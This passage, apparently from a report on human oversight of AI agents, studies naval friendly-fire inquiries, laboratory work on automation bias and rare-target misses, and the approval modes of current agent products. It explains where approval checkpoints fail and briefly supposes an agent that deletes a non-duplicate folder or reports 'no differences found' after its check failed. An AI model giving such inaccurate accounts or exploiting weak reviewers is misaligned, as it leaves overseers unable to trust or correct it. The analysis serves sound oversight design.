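Captain Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, was watching the speedboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. He relied on his air warfare officer for the aircraft. This officer recommended firing at 20 miles and supplied most of the evidence for doing so, which came from the coordinator and the identification supervisor. The correct altitude was available on a console in front of the officer, but he did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The large displays the captain used could not show live altitude.

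Rogers had moved this man to his side because he was the ship's best air warfare officer. An inexperienced officer took over his old post, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the change had removed a double check.

A more senior officer also approved the launch. At 10:21 Vincennes asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the US task force from another ship, whether he concurred. He did, provided that Vincennes warned the aircraft first. Without a usable live data link, Less could not check the identification. He agreed because Vincennes had identified an F-14 and had said it was inbound, so his approval added no information.

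The warnings were not a good test of the label either. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The crew still took the silence as a sign of hostility.

At 20 miles, Rogers rejected the recommendation to fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft that would suggest an attack. He gained more than a minute by waiting. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown thought a delay would have helped in that case, because the Patriot's software would have reclassified the track. A delay is useful when it brings in better evidence, but this one brought Rogers worse evidence. Although Aegis was also updating its track correctly, the updates reached him by word of mouth, and the most important one was a false report that the aircraft was descending.

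The only dissent came at about 10:21, when an officer who had seen the aircraft slowly rising jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement continued.

### How USS Sides judged the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, also tracked the airliner. Its crew read Mode III replies and saw the aircraft climbing. Two crew members judged that it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca and recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. At 10:23, while Rogers was deciding to fire, the captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

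The comparison shows that a nearby crew could read the altitude and the IFF code correctly, which also supports the tapes. It doesn't show that Rogers should have done the same as the captain of Sides, whose decision was easier. The aircraft was flying towards Vincennes but was on course to pass Sides, and of the two ships only Vincennes was in a gun battle. The captain of Sides also didn't have to work out whether the aircraft was an airliner. Besides its path, his reasons were the limited threat that an F-14 posed to ships, the absence of radar signals and what earlier flights had done. Those reasons would have applied even if the aircraft had been an F-14.

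Vincennes had taken command of Sides about three minutes before the launch, so it could have asked Sides for a second opinion by radio. The released report, which has many deletions, records Sides giving the aircraft a final warning but records no message from Sides telling Vincennes that the aircraft looked harmless. Independent evidence existed, but no step in the procedure brought it to the person about to approve the launch.

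### Would correct information have stopped the launch?

The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have settled the matter. He also argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

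Crist and Fogarty seem closer to the truth. Rogers had already held fire once for lack of supporting evidence, and he later listed both the military code and the falling altitude among his reasons for firing. But Crowe's argument points to a problem that a better display would not solve. The crew treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile until somebody showed otherwise, so missing information counted in favour of firing. A warship may need a rule like that, because it can be sunk while the crew waits for proof. An office manager who cannot tell whether a folder is a duplicate does not usually need one, because they can keep the folder.

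Several of the proposed remedies were simple. Fogarty recommended letting the large displays show altitude and finding a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the air warfare officers to confirm important reports, particularly those that change the assessment of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. A check makes sense there because a late report can decide the outcome, and the person approving has the least time to question it.

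### The Gettysburg and the missing replies

The Gettysburg's equipment was failing, whereas the Vincennes' sensors were right and the crew misreported them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes extensively from the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. Ships and aircraft use this network to share their positions. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know IFF was not working at the time. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were sound.

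Other sources of information were weak too. Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the aircraft carrier group it was defending, and it took no part in planning that night's strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and an early warning aircraft had a radar fault. Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly jets had landed. When F/A-18s approached the carrier, Gettysburg's displays showed them as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing.

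A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a threat when the IFF system is less reliable, and the watch did not know whether its system was working. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system gets replies from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile. Silence is then strong evidence of a threat, because it is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet (100% against 2%). If the system is broken and gets no replies from anything, silence is equally likely from both and is not evidence of a threat. The storage agent could mislead its manager in the same way if its comparison program failed to open either folder and then reported "no differences found".

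Both captains got their evidence through the channel that had produced the mistaken recommendation. Each lacked a check that would still have worked if the first report was wrong, such as a look at the altitude readout on the Vincennes in 1988 or a call from the Gettysburg in 2024 to ask the carrier which jets were still in the air. Trusting the machine less would be the wrong lesson from the Vincennes, where the machine had the altitude right, but trusting it more would not have helped on the Gettysburg.

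### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

Gettysburg fired its two missiles within about a minute, late on 21 December GMT. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

By then the strike group's lawyer had seen friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a cruise missile, and someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain, a duty officer, gave no order to cancel the engagement, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes". The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, so others may have tried to stop the ship.

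Gettysburg could fire only with its captain's consent, and the strike group's staff could veto his decisions. A veto is useful only if people can exercise it before the next action. The ship fired the two missiles about a minute apart, so an order after two minutes would have come too late for the second jet. Further delay still mattered, because the ship was also targeting a third jet and nobody could count on it to hold fire.

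Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the investigation's finding that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to ask of someone who had about a minute to realise that the first shot was a mistake. A more useful finding for design is that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but did not apply "forceful backup", the Navy's term for stepping in firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. A warning to Gettysburg that jets were still returning would have come while there was more time to act.

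Making it easier to stop than to continue would also help. Any credible report of friendly fire could suspend further launches until the captain consented again. The Navy has reason to be cautious about such a rule, because even a short suspension could be fatal on a ship under missile attack. An agent deleting folders can pause at the first complaint without that danger.

### Prudent in 1988, not prudent in 2024

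Investigators criticized the decision by Gettysburg's captain to engage, but news reports disagree about one word of their finding. Task & Purpose, Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), The Aviationist and The Washington Times (2025) quote them as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", while The War Zone has "neither responsible nor prudent". "Reasonable" is very likely correct because four of the five outlets use it, though that is weaker evidence if some of them copied it from each other.

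Fogarty, by contrast, found that Rogers had "acted in a prudent manner". The facts were different, but Fogarty also applied a different standard. He judged Rogers on the information Rogers had used, much of it false. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, and held that he could have understood and addressed the faults in his equipment and the weaknesses of his watch team. Rogers might have fared worse by that standard, because the correct altitude was on a console a short distance away.

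An organisation that reviews bad approvals has to choose between these standards. If it asks only whether the approval made sense given the request, a reviewer who never looks beyond the request will always pass. If it considers everything the reviewer could have found, it can blame almost anyone in hindsight. A fairer test is whether the reviewer made the checks the job required. For that, somebody has to specify the checks in advance and leave time for them.

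### What investigations can and cannot show

Investigations are good at showing how a mistake reached the person who approved it. Without the tapes, the inquiry into Flight 655 might well have concluded that the aircraft was descending, because several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet and the ship's first reports gave the same figure. The tapes show that the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, while it was falling. At least one witness had apparently remembered a real altitude but placed it at the wrong time. A company that wants to know why someone approved an agent's action should therefore save what the reviewer saw on the screen, as well as asking the reviewer later.

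Investigations are much worse at showing how often a problem leads to harm, because they start with failures. If officers accepted 99% of spoken reports without checking them, and checking made no difference, about 99% of accident inquiries would still find an unchecked report. Watch changes and helicopter landings also happen on nights when a ship doesn't fire. To find out whether these events raise the risk, investigators would need to compare the accident with similar nights that ended well.

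Correct refusals are especially hard to find. Holding fire on the third jet near Gettysburg may have been one, but the press accounts of the investigation do not explain whether somebody recognised the jet, a cease-fire call got through or the ship ran out of time. The U.S. Department of Defense report on Flight 655 is unusual in giving some figures for ordinary operations. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week in July. The ships evidently left nearly all airliners alone, but a challenge is not a proposal to fire, so these figures do not give a catch rate. Challenges also carried a risk, because one of the two airliners turned as instructed and nearly hit another.

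Hawley objected that the proposed Patriot reprimand relied on hindsight, which can affect what investigators look for as well as how they judge what they find. Investigators also tend to belong to the organisation they are investigating, as Fogarty did when he worked for Central Command. He had no access to the wreckage or flight recorders, which he expected Iran to be best placed to provide.

The public has seen only part of what investigators found. Breaking Defense reports that the Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to problems with training, backup and cohesion and does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although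 it describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. But a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

It is unclear whether the captain lost his job over the shootdown. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary handover, and The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour.

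More recent cases cannot yet fill the gaps. No findings appear to be public on the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) attributes those losses to friendly fire, based on Congressional Research Service data. Central Command also attributes the loss of a US F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026 to friendly fire, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*.

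Fogarty suggested that live missile exercises include some drones that fly like airliners, with the right IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. The Navy could then get the missing numbers by counting how many "airliners" a crew spared and how many attackers it wrongly let through. Crews who expect a trick may be more careful than they would be in real operations, but the Navy would have a record of their correct decisions as well as their mistakes.

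## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, trust and time pressure

Unlike investigations, experiments can show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because the experimenter plants the mistakes and counts how many people notice them. Most participants have been students using simple simulated controls, but some have been airline pilots or Patriot missile officers.

Experiments also distinguish between problems that look the same from outside. A manager who approves the deletion of "Invoices_copy" may have stopped paying attention, stopped expecting bad requests, believed the agent, or been in a hurry. Fixing one of these problems often does little to fix the others.

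### Attention on a quiet watch

The classic experiment is Norman Mackworth's clock test, from the 1940s. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and were supposed to press a key whenever it made a rare double step. In a two-hour session, they missed a larger share of the double steps after the first half-hour than during it.

*The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), gives a similar limit. Even highly motivated operators struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean. A compulsory comment box on an approval form probably has the same weakness.

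People also pay less attention when a machine monitors alongside them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures.

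When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. So the lapses seem to come from competition for attention. A manager who answers email while the agent works is like the participants who had other tasks. One who sits down for 20 minutes to review a list of 25 proposed deletions is more like those who only monitored, which is a reason to review the work in one short sitting at the end.

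These experiments test how well people keep watch, and a checkpoint removes part of that job because the agent stops and asks for approval. The decline in performance over a watch is therefore a bigger problem for a veto, where the manager must notice the bad action in time, than for consent, where the manager only has to examine what is on the screen. The manager can still make mistakes when doing so.

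### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked observers to look for targets in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these observers had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 people to search 1,400 pictures of everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, and to press one key for "present" and another for "absent". Half the participants could also press Escape during the next picture to reverse their last answer. The shares of tools that people missed were:

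| Pictures with a tool | No correction allowed | Correction allowed, first answer | Correction allowed, final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

On their first answers, both groups missed at least three times as many tools when tools were rare. But the people who could correct their answers then found most of the rare tools they had missed, and 94% of their corrections were of misses. People in the other group slowed down slightly after a miss, even though nobody had told them about it, which suggests that some of them also knew they had made a mistake.

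Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence does not influence errors when people can correct them, which is a little stronger than their data support. The final miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but a group of ten people could easily be too small to detect a real effect of that size. The evidence that correction helps is much firmer, since the miss rate fell from 27% to 10% when people could correct their errors.

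The equivalent for an agent's user is an undo. If approved deletions waited a minute before running, a manager who clicked "approve" by reflex could cancel them. This helps only with mistakes the reviewer notices, though. A manager who never opened "Invoices_copy" would have no reason to cancel the deletion.

People were about as good at telling tools from other objects when tools were rare. In the group without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.7% to 0.06% as tools became rare, and the average rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 in both conditions. But people became less willing to say "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes this as a consistent finding in the field. A reviewer can therefore have a high d′ and still miss three times as many bad requests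 when such requests become rare. Companies should measure the catch rate itself, with bad requests about as common in the test as in real use.

The low-prevalence effect may be weaker in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than 3 seconds per picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. One large study of radiologists found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Answering a permission prompt in two seconds is closer to the laboratory task than to reading a scan.

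Some targets appear in far fewer than 1% of searches. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players spotted these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. Frequency may not explain the whole gap if the rare items were also harder to recognise.

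An agent's mistakes could easily be this rare. If 1% of its requests are harmful and the harm takes 20 equally common forms, each form appears in 0.05% of requests. A manager might become good at spotting deletions in the wrong folder, which happen every week, and still miss a file shared with the wrong client.

### Remedies for missed rare targets

Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at, and splitting each picture into two halves. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Studies of adding a second searcher have had conflicting results. The evidence on waiting is also mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay reduced the bias.

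Making reviewers wait before they can click "approve" therefore probably won't help unless new evidence is likely to appear during the wait, as it was in the Tornado case.

Becker and colleagues had more success by adding targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The ordinary condition had 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The other condition added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw the extra displays in one block in the middle of the task, and half of those displays contained a T. Others saw them scattered through the task, all with a T, which raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Both arrangements increased the share of Ts that students found in the real displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

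Later experiments tested how the extra targets helped. When students looked for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Eye tracking showed that students' eyes went more readily to items that resembled the frequent targets, but that students did not inspect more items. The researchers concluded that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone.

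Similarly, many countries require airport security software that projects false images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggested planting faulty proposals to measure a reviewer's catch rate, and these experiments suggest that the planting itself would raise that rate. A higher catch rate is good for safety, but the result would overstate how many mistakes reviewers caught before the planting began, and it might not show how well they catch mistakes unlike the planted ones.

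Planting bad requests also takes up reviewers' time. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, raising the share of bad requests to 10% requires planting 100 more. At 20 seconds each, they add about 33 minutes of review. The extra time may be worthwhile for a team that approves payments all day, but an office manager with 25 deletions to approve would do better to open the folders.

Another approach is to change the question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the effect by asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. This would not work at an airport, because screeners would pick something out of every bag. When other researchers added a second step asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

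The idea looks more promising for a batch of agent actions, although these experiments did not test that. The manager could pick the three most doubtful deletions out of 25, and a program could then compare those folders' contents with the supposed originals. The comparison would not depend on the manager's expectations, and checking three folders in every batch takes little work.

People's expectations also depend on feedback about their past answers. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of searching for road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback. Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without feedback, but they told participants before each set whether targets would be common or rare, which may have shaped their expectations in the same way. Reviewers of agent actions get misleading feedback, because most approvals lead to no complaint.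 Even the approval that destroyed two years of corrected invoices leads to none until the accountant looks for the invoices.

### Wrong advice with the right answer on screen

An agent's request comes with a recommendation, which participants in the search experiments did not receive. In the best-known experiment on how recommendations affect people's decisions, participants received advice that was usually right.

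In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their symbol passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

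Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not seem to explain this. On average, students guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

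The aid still improved the total score. These are the average numbers of correct responses:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 (no instruction to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events but about 6 fewer on the 12 events the aid got wrong. If a failure on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a failure on a routine event, the group with the aid did worse overall. Similarly, an agent that saves a manager hours of sorting but loses the only copy of the invoices could do more harm than good and still score better on almost any count of completed tasks.

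Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Since their answers didn't match what they had done, a company shouldn't rely on asking its reviewers whether they check the agent's claims.

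Of Skitka's two kinds of error, following a wrong instruction is like approving a bad request, and missing an unannounced event is like failing to notice a bad action that the agent never asked about. If the agent decides which actions are risky enough to need approval, it won't request approval for a risky action it misjudges as safe. The manager then has to notice the action without a prompt, like the students who missed 41% of events. Fixed rules enforced by the storage system, such as requiring approval for every deletion, don't depend on the agent's judgment of risk.

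### A second person, a reminder and a lesson

Skitka's next experiment tested three common organisational remedies. It used the same simulator and 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

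The crews also had different training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

Neither the second person, the word "Verify" nor an order to check helped significantly. Learning about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.84 out of 6 to 2.59, a drop of about a third, but had no significant effect on how many unannounced events they missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version.

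The null results don't rule out small benefits. With 48 crews of each size and such variable scores, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error out of six. But a large benefit is unlikely from a banner that reads "Please review carefully", or from a second approver who looks at the same screen while doing something else.

The result on training is more encouraging than the usual summary of this research. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's best-trained students did still follow 43% of the wrong instructions, so it is fair to say that training did not prevent the bias. But an hour's lesson that cut the approval of bad requests by a third would be a good investment for most companies if the effect lasted, which is unknown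 because Skitka measured it only in the same session.

### Consent under time pressure

*Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* tested airline pilots, who, unlike students at a simulator, have a professional routine for checking a machine's proposals. The pilots still missed many conflicts, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at noticing conflicts that came from the automation rather than the controller's instruction, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

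*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains how this can happen. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This helps them notice when the system fails to do something, but they are likely to miss an extra action because they have no reason to look for it. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions on an approach when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots often don't expect the deletion and don't check for it.

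The storage agent could surprise its manager in the same way. Suppose the manager approves "move Contracts to Archive", and the whole company can see everything in Archive. The manager will probably check that the folder has moved but may never check who can now read it. A good prompt would list everything the action changes, with the side effects first, since the reviewer already knows about the requested change.

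People can miss an error even when the information they need is on the screen. Olson mentions a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. A reviewer could miss a mistake in the same way when an approval prompt shows 300 lines of file paths.

Olson's (1999) doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, as one would expect. But low trust in the automation was also associated with poorer detection. One possible explanation is that pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about what it will do. The finding is evidence against the idea that making reviewers more suspicious of an agent will make them better at catching its mistakes.

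*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. Their preferences shifted towards automation that can act on its own initiative when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not very critical. The survey also found that 78% had at some point been surprised by what the automation did.

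Letting low-stakes tasks proceed unless a reviewer vetoes them seems sensible, and it saves the reviewer's attention for requests that matter. Doing this under time pressure is harder to justify for an irreversible action, which would go ahead even if nobody looked at it. When the deadline is artificial, as it usually is for deleting folders, removing the deadline is better than removing the requirement for consent.

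### The order of the evidence

On the Vincennes, the false report that the aircraft was descending came just before the captain decided to fire. Experiments with Patriot officers suggest that the timing of information can change a decision even when its content stays the same.

Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, gave officers in the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, the same facts about an aircraft in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order affected how the officers identified the aircraft and what they decided about engaging it.

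According to Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, people give more weight to their first impression if they can explain away the latest piece of information, and more weight to the latest information if they can't. Both individual officers and two-person teams showed these effects.

A permission prompt usually puts the agent's conclusion first, such as "delete Invoices_copy (duplicate)". A manager who then sees that the copy has a later modification date can easily dismiss the difference, since copying a folder may change its dates. If the prompt began with "412 files differ between these two folders", the manager would need a reason to believe that the copy was a duplicate. Adelman's experiments did not test prompts like these, but the change is easy to try.

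### Security warnings

Computer users have been answering prompts for decades, many of them about security. When warnings are repeated and no consequences follow, people become habituated and respond less to each new one. Habituation resembles approval fatigue, but it can build up over months, so a night's sleep may not reverse it.

In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published field data on more than 25 million displays of such warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but only a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. Most users therefore heeded warnings about dangerous sites, so the claim that people ignore all security warnings is wrong.

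The two browsers had different users and differed in several ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Firefox, for example, required more clicks to get past a certificate warning and could store an exception so that the warning didn't reappear. An agent system could likewise store a permission such as "this agent may rename files in Marketing", which would spare the user many identical prompts but leave those actions unreviewed.

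A high click-through rate is also hard to interpret, for the same reason as a high approval rate. Many certificate warnings come from harmless errors by website operators, and a user who recognises the site may be right to continue. Neither browser's figures show how many ignored warnings were about real attacks. If most warnings are false, the best way to get people to read them is probably to show fewer false ones.

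### Students, professionals and real stakes

Much of this evidence comes from students who had little to lose. Fleck and Mitroff paid theirs $15 or gave them course credit. Higher stakes may well make people more careful. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that one kind of motivation weakens the tendency to miss rare targets. But work can also give people reasons to approve that students in a laboratory lack, as when the office manager wants the storage bill down by Friday.

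Experience protects people less than one might hope. The pilots who shut down an engine had far more training than Skitka's students, and the officers at Fort Bliss were using the system they worked with. People may even learn the wrong lesson from experience if the machine is nearly always right. Skitka's aid gave a wrong instruction 6 times in little more than an hour of flying. A manager whose agent makes one serious mistake a year would have almost no chance to learn from its errors, and a year of good results could lead the manager to trust it. The experiments are too short to show how this affects a person's catch rate, though the results for ultra-rare items give some reason to expect it to be lower than in the laboratory.

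Laboratory tasks are easier than real reviews in another respect. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so they could check the aid at a glance. Reviewers of an agent's actions often have to work out where to look for reliable evidence, and finding it may take ten minutes. The share of wrong instructions that students followed could therefore underestimate how often reviewers approve wrong actions. It could also overestimate this, because students had to steer continuously while they answered, and most people reviewing deletions can stop what they are doing.

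The experiments on teams are the least like real organisations. Skitka's pairs shared one display and had one short practice session together, so the second person could add little beyond a second look at the same information. In the shootdowns, the people who could have helped were elsewhere and had different information. An experiment closer to those cases would give the second reviewer a separate source of evidence and measure how often the pair caught mistakes the first reviewer had missed.

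## Approval prompts in current agents and how users answer them

Users of coding agents answer approval requests all day while working on their own files and to their own deadlines, so records of their answers are much less artificial than laboratory experiments. But researchers didn't plant the mistakes in these requests, so they don't know how many there were to catch.

The records also come from products whose makers often change when the agents stop for approval. One of the best-known designs of 2025 had largely disappeared by late 2026.

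### OpenAI's three tiers

In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, and sorted its actions into three tiers. Operator asked for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases, required the user to supervise it on certain sensitive sites ("watch mode"), and refused some tasks. ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator later that year, kept the tiers. At its launch, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*, sending an email required "active supervision" and the agent would refuse to make a bank transfer.

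OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser on a computer in the cloud. ChatGPT Work keeps the first tier almost unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent should ask before any action that is hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. ChatGPT Work also adds an earlier checkpoint, where by default the user approves each new website. The user can instead let software check the address or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against the last option. Allowing a site does not remove the later confirmations.

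Watch mode does not appear in the description of the cloud browser. Users can turn off their computer while the agent continues a task, which would be hard to combine with constant supervision. Losing that supervision may matter little, since participants in Parasuraman's flight simulation supervised badly when they had other work to do.

Agents still refuse some requests, but it is harder to tell which ones. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may deny some requests involving connected services, such as email, instead of asking the user, but does not list them. OpenAI has also replaced some refusals with requests to the user. In July 2026, it wrote that the cloud browser would stop a task if a website required a sign-in or a payment. By the autumn, the browser could handle both, using a secure form for the sign-in and asking for confirmation before the payment.

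### Actions, boundaries and plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes that determine when it stops for approval (Anthropic, *Permission modes*). In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Another mode lets it edit and delete files in the project folder without asking. "Bypass permissions" allows nearly every action without asking. New sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, unless the user or their company has chosen another mode.

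Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files and writes a plan but normally can't edit anything until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

If the user picks the first option, the plan may be the last thing a person approves. In the storage example, the manager would accept "delete duplicates" and never see a request to delete "Invoices_copy". Users can also easily approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally switches between modes but approves the plan when one is waiting. Someone who wants to leave plan mode has to press Escape first.

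OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, usually limited to the project folder with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex can edit files and run commands inside the sandbox without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

A boundary limits how far damage can spread, but an action inside it may still be irreversible. Codex partly addresses this by recommending automatic editing only in folders under version control, where a program such as Git keeps earlier versions of the files. For other folders, it recommends starting in read-only mode. By default, it also stops the agent from changing Git's history. Checking before the agent starts that files can be recovered is easier than judging each deletion, but the protection is incomplete because Git keeps only the versions that somebody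 has saved to it.

Whether Codex stops for approval can also depend on how it reaches the files. If the company's storage appeared on the manager's computer as an ordinary folder inside the sandbox, Codex could delete "Invoices_copy" without a prompt. If it reached the same storage through a connected app whose delete function was labeled "destructive", it would always have to ask. This rule applies only if the app's maker has added the label.

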